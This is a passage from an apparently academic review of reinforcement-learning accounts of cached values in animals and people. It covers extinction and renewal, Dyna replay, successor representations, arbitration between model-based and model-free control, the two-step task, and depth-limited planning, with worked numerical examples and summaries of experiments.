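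The trap affects attraction and aversion differently. The agent returns to a state whose value is too high, and each visit lowers the value. It avoids a state whose value is too low, so that value stays too low. Outdated aversions should therefore outlast outdated attractions. But this persistence does not count toward the fourth mark, because it results from a lack of contact with the state.

An outdated high value can also survive in part, because the agent may stop visiting the state before the value is fully corrected. Suppose a state that used to be worth 1 now leads to nothing, and the agent has another option worth 0.6. With a learning rate α of 0.1, five visits bring the old state's value down to 0.59. The agent then prefers the alternative and stops visiting the old state, so its value stays at 0.59 even though the true value is 0. If the alternative disappears a year later, the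 agent will go back to the old state as though it still led to something.

### Responses that come back

Extinction is the fading of a learned response through repeated experience without reward. In the formulas above, extinction is unlearning, because each visit overwrites part of the old value without keeping a copy. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports that a large class of conditioning models that correct errors this way also treat extinction as unlearning, and that there is wide agreement this is wrong. An extinguished response can return after time passes (spontaneous recovery), after the animal gets the reward without the cue (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to where it was first trained (renewal).

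In the usual renewal experiment, an animal learns a response in one setting, goes through extinction in another, and responds again when it returns to the first. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) notes that researchers have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons, with both pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. *The Plasticity of Extinction* treats extinction as new learning that leaves the old learning in place, whether the responding was for food or for drugs such as cocaine.

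A cached-value learner can produce renewal if its values depend on the setting as well as the cue. Suppose it values a lever by adding a weight for the lever to a weight for the room. Training in room 1 brings both weights to 0.5, for a total of 1. Room 2 starts with a weight of 0, so the total there is 0.5 at first. Extinction in room 2 lowers both weights equally until they cancel, at 0.25 for the lever and −0.25 for the room. Back in room 1, the total is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Most of the old value returns because half of the reduction was in room 2's weight, which doesn't count in room 1.

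Free food in the training room could produce reinstatement by raising the room's weight. Spontaneous recovery is harder to explain this way, because none of these weights changes while the animal sits in its home cage. Many researchers instead suppose that extinction forms a second memory that competes with the original.

An animal that starts responding again behaves much as it would if its forecast of food depended on circumstances. The response returns when food is more likely, such as in the room where it used to arrive or at the sight of food itself. Even after a long gap, conditions may have changed back. If the animal had wanted the cue for its own sake, it would not have stopped responding in the second room merely because no food came. The returning response does count against simple caching, and it makes the fourth mark harder to apply, since an experimenter who sees a response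 die out in one room has tested the value only in that room.

### Correction without new visits

An agent that also has a model of its world can correct a cached value without acting in that world. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, the agent learns from simulated experience. It picks a state and action that it remembers, uses its model to predict the reward and next state, and applies the ordinary model-free update as if this had just happened. The agent still chooses every action using its cached values, and uses the model only to train them.

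The maze rat from the first section has stored values of 4 for turning left at the start and 3 for turning right. It then finds 1 instead of 4 in the best box. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, simulating the last turn lowers its value from 4 to 2.5, and then simulating the first turn lowers the value of turning left from 4 to 3.25. A second round lowers these values to 1.75 and 2.5. Turning left now has a lower value than turning right, so the rat turns right on its next run, although it has not been through the maze since the change.

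Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for this kind of correction in people. Their task had a starting screen with two buttons, here called A and B, each of which led to a different second screen with two further buttons. It had four phases:

1. Participants made 20 choices on the starting screen, without rewards, and saw which second screen each button led to.
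2. They made 20 more choices there for money. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent, and the trial ended without a second screen.
3. They made 30 choices on the second screens only. The screen that followed A paid 1 or 2 cents, and the one that followed B paid 10 or 25.
4. They made 10 choices on the starting screen again, with the payments hidden until the end and no second screen.

A purely model-free learner should still prefer A in the last phase, since it has never reached a large reward after pressing B. A planner that understands the task should also prefer A, because only the first button counts and A gives more reward. A Dyna agent should move towards B, because simulation has added the value of the high-reward second screen to the cached value of B.

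In the first experiment, with 119 students, participants chose B about 12 per cent of the time in the second phase and 56 per cent in the last. Others counted tones during the third phase, which was meant to leave them less capacity for simulation, and they chose B only 41 per cent of the time in the last phase. In another experiment all 106 participants counted tones, but some then rested for three minutes while listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev. Those who rested chose B 54 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those who did not. Extra practice on the second screens also made up for the counting, but the effect of rest is more telling because rest gave people time without new information.

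People might have been planning two steps ahead in the last phase because they misunderstood it. To check this, Gershman and his colleagues had participants count tones during that phase instead, which should disrupt planning. Counting tones made no detectable difference, even in a version whose instructions said that payments did not depend on the second screen. In that version, 92 people still chose B a little under half the time. Gershman and his colleagues acknowledge that their data don't rule out every other account, and that more elaborate planning models could explain some of the results.

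If their reading is right, replay updated cached values to match the rewards on the second screens, but this led people to give up a cent to press a button whose value came from a screen they were not going to see. The second screen's value affected their choices after its reward was no longer available, which resembles the first mark. The last phase had only ten choices and no feedback, so it could not show whether the preference would have faded.

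Replay can also restore an outdated value. If the maze rat's model still listed 4 for the best box, each round of simulation would push the stored value back towards 4 and undo what the rat had learned from real visits. *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Roice, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in artificial agents, such background planning often does worse than model-free learning, despite using more memory and computation. Learned models are inaccurate and can generate states that could never occur, especially when the agent runs them many steps ahead.

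### Storing where things lead, apart from what they are worth

Replay takes time. A different remedy is to store the forecast in a form that makes some corrections immediate. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced, keeps a table M(s,s′) of how often the agent can expect to be in each state s′ after starting from s, with later visits discounted. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets out, the value of a state then comes from multiplying these expected visits by the rewards and adding up the results. When rewards depend only on the state, this is

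V(s) = M(s,s₁)R(s₁) + M(s,s₂)R(s₂) + …

The rat walks from the door to the lever and then to the pellet in the magazine. With γ at 0.9, the expected discounted visits from the door are 1 for the door, 0.9 for the lever and 0.81 for the magazine. Only the magazine has a reward, which is 1, so the door is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, the same as its ordinary cached value. If the rat learns that the pellet is now worth −1, the door's value immediately becomes −0.81.

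The agent learns the table by TD updates, with expected visits in place of expected reward, so it caches the routes but not the rewards. If someone blocks the way from the lever to the magazine and then puts the rat down at the lever, where it finds the obstacle, the entry for the lever changes. The entry for the door still lists 0.81 visits to the magazine until the rat has walked from the door again.

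*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to test people. In the first experiment, 58 participants played 20 short games. In each game, they first saw two sequences of three pictures, one of which led to a larger reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In some games the two rewards had been swapped, and in others each second picture now led to the last picture of the other sequence. Either change made the formerly worse starting picture the better one. Finally, participants said which starting picture they preferred.

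An agent with only ordinary cached values would miss both the swapped rewards and the swapped routes, because nobody saw the starting pictures again. A full planner would adjust equally well to both. An agent with only a successor representation would adjust to the rewards but not the routes. Participants adjusted more to the rewards, but they still adjusted to the routes far more than in games where nothing had changed. They were also slower to answer after the routes changed. Momennejad and her colleagues conclude that people combine a successor representation with something more flexible, either planning or replay.

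People might simply learn new rewards faster than new routes, and so need no successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner like this as one of its rival models. A second experiment by Momennejad and colleagues is evidence against that explanation. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition a large new reward appeared behind a choice they had not been making in one of the middle rooms. Only a reward had changed, but a successor table built on their old choices would still predict the old destination. Participants adjusted to this about as poorly as to a changed route.

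A successor representation, which stores predictions of the states that will follow each state, produces a different kind of outdated value. An agent that uses one stops valuing a state as soon as it learns that the reward the state leads to is worthless, so the state fails the first mark. If the reward is still good but the state no longer leads to it, the agent keeps going to that state until its own visits correct the stored predictions, which fade by the same formula as a cached value.

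### A separate value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a cheaper way for an animal to keep up with its own needs. It stores one cached value for each kind of reward, such as food and water, and trains each with its own TD error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

When the animal has to choose, it multiplies each value by its current need for that reward, mᵢ, and adds up the results:

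V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

If being at the lever has a food value of 0.9 and a water value of 0, it is worth 0.9 to a hungry rat and nothing to a full one. The rat doesn't have to press the lever while full to learn this, and it needs no model of where the lever leads. The scheme can also reproduce the behaviour of Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats, because a separate value for salt could count against the lever one day and in its favour the next. But the animal would need an inborn way to set the weight for a need it has never felt.

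The scheme takes much less memory than a successor representation. On a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stores 3 × 36 = 108 values, while a successor table has 36 × 36 = 1,296 entries. The evidence from the brain is limited. Millidge and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary test, reanalysing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey that was getting either banana or juice. Some neurons responded more to cues for banana and others to cues for juice.

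The kinds of reward would also have to be quite narrow. Manusky's lightly trained mice distinguished between chocolate and vanilla, so one weight for all sweet drinks would not be enough. Illness raises the same difficulty, since a rat sickened by one food still needs to eat. A change of need also affects only the weights. If the lever stops delivering food while the rat is still hungry, the lever's food value stays at 0.9 until the rat has pressed it and received nothing.

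## Choosing between stored and freshly computed values

Replay, successor tables and separate values for separate needs all improve what the learner has stored. An animal that can plan can also ignore an outdated value and work out afresh where its actions lead. Arbitration determines how much the stored and freshly computed estimates each control a choice. It is the main limit on the influence of outdated cached values, because a state whose reward has gone bad still attracts the animal only to the extent that the stored value controls the choice.

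### Using the more certain estimate

In 2005 Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever estimate is likely to be more accurate. Their model has two controllers: a planner that searches a tree of possible futures, and a cache that looks up stored values. Each gives every action a value, which here means the probability that the action eventually leads to reward. Each also has an uncertainty about that value. Formally, a controller has a probability distribution over the possible values, whose mean is the estimate and whose variance is the uncertainty. For each action, the model uses

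- the planner's mean, if the planner's variance is smaller
- the cache's mean, otherwise

The agent is then more likely to choose actions with higher values. The rule compares only the variances, so a low estimate can replace a high one if it is more certain. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds. If a lever delivers a reward half the time and a controller has learned this probability exactly, the controller has no uncertainty about the lever, even though the outcome of the next press is unpredictable.

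The cache is slow to become certain because it learns by bootstrapping, and a value copied from an uncertain value is also uncertain. Certainty therefore spreads backwards from the food one step at a time, as value does. The planner can use the first pellet at once, because its next search applies the new information to every action that leads to the magazine. In the simulations, the two controllers started out equally uncertain, and the planner was always more certain early in training.

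The planner is at a disadvantage in a large tree because it can't search every branch. Daw and colleagues modeled the resulting errors as noise that adds to the planner's uncertainty at every step of the search, while looking up a stored value adds almost no uncertainty.

Both controllers also gradually discount old experience because the world may change, so neither controller's uncertainty falls to zero. Without this discounting, the cache's uncertainty would eventually disappear while the search noise remained, and the cache would control every action.

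The table illustrates the rule with invented numbers. In this example, each step of search adds 0.003 to the variance, and evaluating a lever press takes two steps while evaluating a magazine entry takes one.

| Situation | Planner: ignorance + search noise | Cache | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | 0.015 + 0.006 = 0.021 | 0.035 | Planner |
| Lever, extensive training | 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.010 | 0.009 | Cache |
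| Magazine, extensive training | 0.004 + 0.003 = 0.007 | 0.008 | Planner |
| Lever, extensive training, two actions for two foods | 0.008 + 0.006 = 0.014 | 0.018 | Planner |

In the last row, the animal has divided its experience between more states and actions, so it has less recent evidence about each. This hurts cached values more than freshly computed ones because caching uses experience less efficiently.

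Daw and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. When they devalued the food, the planner's values fell but the cached values did not, so behaviour changed only where the planner was in control. Overtrained lever pressing became insensitive to devaluation, while magazine entries stayed sensitive, as did both actions in the task with two foods. Rats had shown the same results, which the model was meant to explain.

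The agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the researchers knew the pattern beforehand and did not try to match the actual response rates. The agreement also depends on how much noise they assumed. If each step in the table added 0.002 instead of 0.003, the planner's variance for the overtrained lever would be 0.008, and the rat would never form a habit.

One of the model's new predictions concerns the rats that had to taste a food again before they would stop working for it. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting reduces the uncertainty in what the planner has already learned, so the planner takes over from the cache. The usual account is that tasting teaches the rat that it now dislikes the food. If Daw and colleagues are right, rats whose caching system has been disabled should not need the extra taste.

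Their account treats both controllers as ways of pursuing the same rewards, which bears on whether cached values are goals. The cache takes control of lever pressing because its forecast has become dependable, so the rat need not have come to value being at the lever for its own sake.

### Planning only when it is worth the time

In the 2005 model, both controllers finish their calculations before the comparison, so giving control to the cache saves no time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that animals get faster with practice. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and look back and forth between the paths, which looks like planning, and they do this less as they learn the maze. Dolan and Dayan add that the rats that hesitate most in this way are the better learners, and that damage to the hippocampus,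 a region involved in memory and navigation, abolishes the behaviour.

Keramati and colleagues therefore ask whether planning is worth the time it takes. Their answer depends on how much the agent would gain by learning the true value q of an action. The information is useful only if it changes the choice, which can happen in two ways:

- The action currently looks best, but q is below the value of the second-best action. The gain is the second-best value minus q.
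- The action does not look best, but q is above the value of the action that does. The gain is q minus that best value.

In all other cases the gain is zero. Averaging the gain over the cache's distribution for the action gives the value of perfect information, or VPI. The agent plans if

VPI > R × T

where R is the average reward it has recently been getting per second and T is the number of seconds that planning takes. The product is the reward it could expect to miss while it thinks.

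Suppose one action is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 1.2, so its average is 0.8, and the alternative is worth 0.5. Finding out that the first action is worth 0.4 would make the agent switch and gain 0.1, while finding out that it is worth 1.2 would change nothing. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the agent earns 0.02 units of reward per second and planning takes one second, planning is worthwhile because the agent gives up only 0.02 to gain an expected 0.05. After more practice, the agent might have narrowed the first action's value down to 0.7 or 0.9. The first action is then better than the alternative either way, so the VPI is zero and the agent uses the cached value.

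When Keramati and colleagues simulated an agent with 40 training trials, it was still planning at the time of the devaluation, and its preference for the lever disappeared at once. An agent with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and it kept pressing the lever. During the test, no food arrived, so the average reward gradually fell and the agent lost less reward by taking time to plan. The cached values of the two available actions also moved closer together, which made checking them more useful. The agent eventually started planning again and gave up its preference for the lever, so under this rule an outdated value can lose control of behavior before it has fallen to zero.

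The rule also explains why rats that practice with two levers for two equally good foods stay sensitive to devaluation. Neither lever is clearly better, so checking their values remains useful. If one food were much better than the other, the rule predicts that the rats would form a habit, whereas the 2005 rule predicts that they would keep planning. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

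Their best evidence comes from response times. In one experiment, people had to learn whether to respond or hold back for each of two stimuli, and the correct answers later switched without warning. People took longer to begin a response while working out the rule, both at the start and after the switch, than once they were applying it. The time they took to complete the movement stayed the same, so general hesitancy is an unlikely explanation. The model also reproduces the finding that unpractised people take longer to respond when there are more options. However, it predicts that each added option increases the time by the same amount, whereas in the experiments the increases get smaller.

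One weakness of the rule is that it assumes planning always gives the right answer. An animal in an unfamiliar place might spend time searching a model that contains almost nothing.

### Using the system that has predicted better

Lee, Shimojo and O’Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, base arbitration on each system's record of predictions. A model-based system predicts which state will come next, so its mistakes are state prediction errors. A model-free system makes reward prediction errors. As Kool and colleagues describe the rule, a system is reliable if its recent errors have been small, and the model-free system gets a fixed advantage because it takes less effort. These quantities determine a weight w between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses by

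Q(s,a) = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value)

Unlike the 2005 rule, this method applies one weight to all actions together, and neither system has to be completely in control. Suppose that pressing a lever has a cached value of 0.9, but a rat that is no longer hungry calculates that it is worth 0. If w, the weight on planning, is 0.7, the combined value is 0.27. An outdated cached value can therefore still influence choices when planning has most of the weight.

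Brain scans provide the main support for this rule. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the front of the brain, rises and falls with the reliability of both systems. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* repeated this finding and reports that the activity most closely follows the reliability of whichever system is more reliable at the time. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* scanned 28 people and found state prediction errors in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum.

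These correlations do not establish that the prefrontal region arbitrates. It may also have a more general role, since *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found activity in an overlapping area when people weighed what they had learned themselves against what they had learned from others. Experiments on rats give stronger causal evidence. Damage to the infralimbic cortex makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, and Daw and colleagues mention the suggestion that this region helps settle the competition. But the damage might equally weaken the habit itself.

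### The two-step task

A devaluation test usually gives an experimenter one chance to see which system is in control. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeats the test on every trial. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial they first chose between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to one second screen, say a blue one, 70 per cent of the time and to a red one 30 per cent of the time. Choosing B reversed these odds. On the second screen they chose between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances changed slowly throughout the experiment, so people had to keep learning.

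The informative trials are those on which the less likely screen appears. Suppose someone chooses A, arrives at red, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed it. A model-based learner concludes that red is now the better screen. If red's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and blue's stays at 0.5, the calculation is

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

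B = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

so the model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B. The full set of predictions for the next first choice is:

| Previous trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

The effect of winning on the next choice therefore distinguishes model-free from model-based control. The effect doesn't depend on the screen under model-free control, but it reverses after an unusual screen under model-based control.

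As a group, the participants showed both signatures. When the researchers fitted a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the typical weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Individuals differed widely. Winning had a clear positive effect in 14 of the 17, and the reversal was clear in 10.

The brain scans fit less well with the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, which was expected to reflect only model-free prediction errors, also reflected model-based predictions, and did so more in people whose choices were more model-based. If this activity trains cached values, those values may include more knowledge of the task than simple TD learning would give them.

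### Load, stress and stakes

Kool and colleagues review several later experiments that changed the balance between the two kinds of control in this task. In one, people sometimes had to remember two numbers, and which was physically larger, while they made their choices. On those trials they relied strongly on the model-free strategy and showed almost no sign of planning. In another, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and model-free control increased. Stress also shifts people towards model-free control, though less so in people with a large working memory.

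These results suggest that planning needs mental resources that are in short supply, but people might plan whenever those resources are free. Kool and colleagues argue instead that people weigh what planning earns against what it costs. Their rule is to plan if

average reward from planning − cost of effort > average reward from the cache

The agent learns both averages from experience with the task. The drawbacks of planning include the time it takes and the attention it diverts from other uses.

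The two-step task is poorly suited to testing whether people plan more when rewards are higher, because planning brings hardly any extra money in it. Kool and colleagues found this in simulations, and it happens partly because a single win or loss is weak evidence of a symbol's true chance of paying out. Among 197 people who did the task, those who planned more did not earn significantly more.

They therefore built a new version of the task in which planning leads to higher rewards. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the reward on each planet changes over time. If a ship from the first pair has just reached a planet with a high reward, a model-based learner will also choose the ship in the second pair that goes there. A model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. Among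 the 184 participants, those who planned more earned more, with a correlation of 0.55.

The researchers then told participants before each trial whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large. Participants planned more for the larger rewards in the new task but not in the original one, where planning does not increase earnings. They were apparently estimating whether planning was useful, since simply thinking harder when more money was at stake would have increased planning in both tasks.

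The rules based on uncertainty or reliability have difficulty explaining the result, because multiplying a reward by five does not make either system's predictions more accurate. Under Keramati's rule, larger rewards favor planning because they increase what an agent gains by choosing correctly. But the rule assumes planning gives perfect information, so it would probably predict more planning for large rewards in the original task as well.

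Kool and colleagues also raise a problem of regress. If arbitration is meant to save effort, the agent should not need a demanding calculation to decide whether a demanding calculation is worthwhile. Keramati and colleagues reply that a short formula gives the VPI without any search. Kool and colleagues prefer to avoid the calculation, and propose that the agent learns by model-free means how well each way of choosing has worked.

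### Does the task reveal cached values at all?

The evidence from people depends on interpreting the two signatures correctly. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the apparent model-free control comes from people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task. For example, someone who believes that the first symbol itself affects the chance of winning would choose A again after winning with it, whichever screen had appeared. The choice would look model-free, even though the person had used a model to make it.

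Their evidence comes partly from simulations, in which purely model-based agents with wrong models produced results that looked like a mixture of the two strategies. They also found that many participants had misunderstood the task in important ways. When they gave people fuller instructions, the choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, tried one version with 21 people. Its instructions used a story about magic carpets that explained why the carpets sometimes went to the unusual place. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a later study that used the same story, describes a tutorial, a seven-question quiz, and 25 practice trials.

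Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that small changes to the task's design can make a purely model-free agent produce the reversal that is supposed to identify planning.

This is a serious criticism of the 61 per cent figure, and of any study that treats such a number as a measure of how much someone relies on cached values. It has less force against the idea of arbitration. Full instructions give people an accurate model without their having to learn it, so the finding that they then use it fits all the rules above. That finding doesn't show what people do when they have to discover a task's structure for themselves, as rats always do. A muddled model could explain some of the effects of load and stakes if people get more muddled when distracted, but it is harder to see why larger rewards would reduce the muddle in one task and not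 the other.

The spaceship task removes one source of confusion, because it has no unusual outcomes to explain. But a person who forgets which ship in the second pair flies to the red planet can't transfer what they learned from the first pair, so they would look model-free.

In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used the spaceship task to test whether people learn when planning is useful. They divided 140 students into two groups. For the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair of ships as on the previous trial 80 per cent of the time, so repeating a successful choice worked fairly well. The second group switched to the other pair 80 per cent of the time, so they had to transfer what they had learned between pairs much more often. Nobody told the students about this difference. Both groups then did 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time.

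In this second phase, the students who had seen more changes were more model-based. The effect was fairly small, at 0.4 standard deviations, but both groups were by then doing the same task, so only their earlier experience could explain it. Held and colleagues interpret this as learning to arbitrate according to costs and benefits. Alternatively, the group with more changes may have planned more because extra practice at connecting the two pairs had made planning easier. In the cost–benefit rule, that would lower the cost of planning rather than raise the estimate of its rewards.

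### What arbitration leaves in place

Arbitration chooses which estimate controls behaviour, but it doesn't correct the other one. If a rat's planner takes over after its food has gone bad, the cached value of being at the lever is still 0.9. The planner may even prevent that value from being corrected by keeping the rat away from the lever. This is the avoidance trap again, but with a value that is too high. If something later stops the rat from planning, the old value can control its behaviour again at nearly full strength.

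Robert Hardwick's experiment with time limits is a human example of an old response surviving in this way. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, the effect of practice, 4,000 trials against about 40, disappeared once people had more than about 600 milliseconds to answer. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that the habits were active all along and that slower, goal-directed choices normally hid them. (The habits might come from repetition instead of cached values, but the same would apply to either.)

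People can keep some control over a habit under time pressure. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* had people learn a sequence of movements, then gave them 600 milliseconds to respond. Its models suggest that at least half the participants let the habit influence them more when it agreed with their goal than when the two conflicted.

Arbitration can also favour the cache when the cached value is wrong, because it relies on past experience to assess the cache. In the table at the start of this section, the overtrained lever has a variance of 0.009 in the cache and 0.010 in the planner. Spoiling the food away from the lever changes neither variance in that example, so the cache stays in control even though the planner has the correct value. The rule from Keramati and colleagues computes VPI entirely from the cache's distributions. In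 their simulation of a task whose rules reverse, the agent needs several trials before those distributions widen enough to restart planning. A reliability rule similarly cannot respond until prediction errors occur. The averages that Kool and colleagues use resemble cached values for ways of choosing, so they can also be out of date.

People can sometimes respond faster than this. In the experiment by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, participants who had trained for three days greatly reduced their pressing as soon as they were told that an outcome now meant losing money. Perhaps they had never formed a habit. If they had, the announcement must have prompted them to plan, which a rule based only on the cache's record can't explain. Keramati and colleagues accept that their rule has this limitation, since spoken instructions change the planner's information but not the cached values or the VPI.

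When the agent has not noticed a change at all, the planner's model still contains the old outcome, so arbitration can only choose between two wrong estimates, one from the planner and one from the cache.

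## Planning that aims at states with cached value

A planner with unlimited time would need no cached values, because it could follow every action through to its last consequence. Real planners have to stop somewhere and estimate what the rest of the future is worth, and a cached value can supply that estimate. The agent adds the stored and computed values together, so they don't compete for control of the choice, and the stored value helps determine which states the plan aims for.

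### Planning a few moves ahead

Okitsu and Sakai's simulated agent used this method, called partial evaluation. It took the rewards it had worked out during its search and added the discounted cached value of the state where the search stopped. An agent that searches no moves ahead relies on cached values alone, and one that searches to the end of the task plans everything. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues call the cases in between "plan-until-habit" in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016).

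Suppose a rat has learned that a bridge leads to a platform, where it can eat a pellet worth 1, and that a tunnel leads to an alcove, where it can drink water worth 0.5. Eating or drinking ends the trial, and γ is 0.9. The platform has a cached value of 1 and the alcove 0.5. The experimenter now gives the rat an aversion to the pellets somewhere else, so that a pellet is worth 0, and replaces the bridge with a ramp. The rat sees the ramp and knows it no longer likes the pellets, so its model is fully correct, but the platform's cached value is still 1.

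| Moves searched | Ramp, platform, pellet | Tunnel, alcove, water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 | 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41 | Ramp |
| 3 | 0.81 × 0 = 0 | 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41 | Tunnel |

A rat with only cached values would walk to where the bridge used to be. The rat that searches two moves ahead does better, because it works out a route it has never taken, but that route leads to a place with nothing it wants. If it searches three moves ahead, the search reaches the pellet and uses the pellet's current worth instead of the platform's cached value.

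Planning therefore limits the influence of an outdated cached value only if the planner searches beyond the state with that value. Searching a little further doesn't always improve the choice. With a one-move search, this rat would have chosen the tunnel, because the ramp is new and has no cached value yet.

If the rat plans again after every move, it never reaches the platform and so never corrects the platform's value. Once it is on the ramp, a search of two moves includes the pellet, so going on is worth 0, while going back towards the tunnel is worth about 0.36, and the rat turns round. At the start, the pellet is again three moves away and the ramp again scores 0.81, so the rat sets out once more. A rat that stuck to its first plan would reach the platform and find nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, one such visit would bring the ramp's score level with the tunnel's, and a second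 would put it well below. The platform shows the first and third marks, but it would soon fail the fourth.

Game-playing programs that combine search with a value network have the same design. The program searches ahead from the current position, and a neural network trained to predict how games turn out scores the positions where the search stops. If the network overrates a position, the program can play a series of well-chosen moves to reach it. A longer search may expose the mistake, but only if the position's weakness shows up within the extra moves.

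### Evidence that people plan this way

Keramati and colleagues tested partial evaluation with a longer version of the two-step task. Participants made a first choice that led to one of two middle screens, then a second choice that led to one of four final screens. Each choice led to its usual screen 70 per cent of the time. Only one final screen held a reward at a time, and the reward moved about every five trials.

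After a win, a full planner aims for the final screen that held the reward. Someone who plans only one step ahead aims for the middle screen they passed through, because the win raised its cached value. The two planners can make different first choices, because a final screen reached by an unusual second move is easier to reach from the other middle screen.

| First and second moves before a win | Full planner | Plans one step, then uses cached value | Cached values only |
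|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups showed signs of full planning, but these were weaker under time pressure. The one-step pattern was stronger in the hurried group after wins, but did not differ between the groups after losses. For both groups, the model that best fitted the first choice mixed full planning with one-step planning and had no purely model-free part. Kool and colleagues summarise the effect of time pressure as a shift to purely model-free choice, which doesn't match that analysis.

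The middle screens never gave a reward, so a person who looked one step ahead and ignored everything after that would have had no preference between them. The one-step planners did have a preference, so they must have had some stored value for those screens. The second row of the table shows the human counterpart of the rat on the ramp, a one-step planner who returns to the middle screen from which the reward is now harder to reach.

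This is fairly direct evidence for the third mark in people, but it comes from only thirty participants. Feher da Silva and Hare's objection to the shorter task also applies here: people with a mistaken model of the task can appear to mix strategies. No reward became worthless in this experiment, so the cached values misled people for a few trials at most.

### Choosing a goal by habit

Partial evaluation assumes that the agent can score all the plans within reach. Outside the laboratory, there are far too many possible goals for that. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may instead store a value for pursuing each goal in a given kind of situation, then plan only for the goal they have picked. Their example is a journalist for whom "obtain interviews" was a good goal yesterday and will be again today. The journalist can pick that goal by habit but still has to plan how to get each interview,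 because reaching the president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident.

Cushman and Morris (2015) tested this idea in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*. As Kool and colleagues (Cushman among them) describe the task, people chose on each trial between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and the other two usually led to a red one. Each of the four had the same low probability of leading to a green screen instead.

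The informative trials are those on which someone chose action 1, landed on green by chance and received a reward. These trials can show whether that outcome makes the person more likely to choose action 3 the next time it is offered.

- If people store values only for actions, the reward strengthens action 1 and does nothing for action 3.
- If they plan fully, they raise the value of green, but green is equally likely after every action. With a chance of 20 per cent, for instance, raising green's value by 0.1 adds 0.02 to all four actions, which leaves the choice between them as it was.
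- If they store a value for aiming at blue, the reward raises that value, because blue was what they were aiming at. Action 3 also leads to blue, so they should choose it more.

In several experiments, people did become more likely to choose action 3. The reward had apparently strengthened their tendency to aim at blue, although they had not visited blue on that trial.

This differs from partial evaluation, in which a state's cached value changes only when the agent visits the state or simulates a visit. The two mechanisms make different predictions for the three-stage task. Keramati and colleagues point out that if winning strengthened whatever goal a person had been aiming at, people would repeat their first choice after any win, but their participants did not. People may use each mechanism in different circumstances. Kool and colleagues say it is unclear whether such strategies operate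 together or people switch between them.

The result has other possible explanations. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose the reverse hierarchy, in which a goal-directed process chooses between single actions and whole habitual sequences. This fits the result poorly, because a sequence that starts with action 1 gives people no reason to take action 3. A better explanation is that people had learned to treat actions 1 and 3 as the same kind of action, so a reward for one counted for both. The stored value would then belong to a category of actions, and blue would not be a goal. People might also have wrongly believed that aiming at blue made a lucky green screen more likely, in which case planning alone would favour action 3.

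At most, the experiment shows that past reward affects which goals people pick, not that they keep picking a goal once it is no longer worth pursuing.

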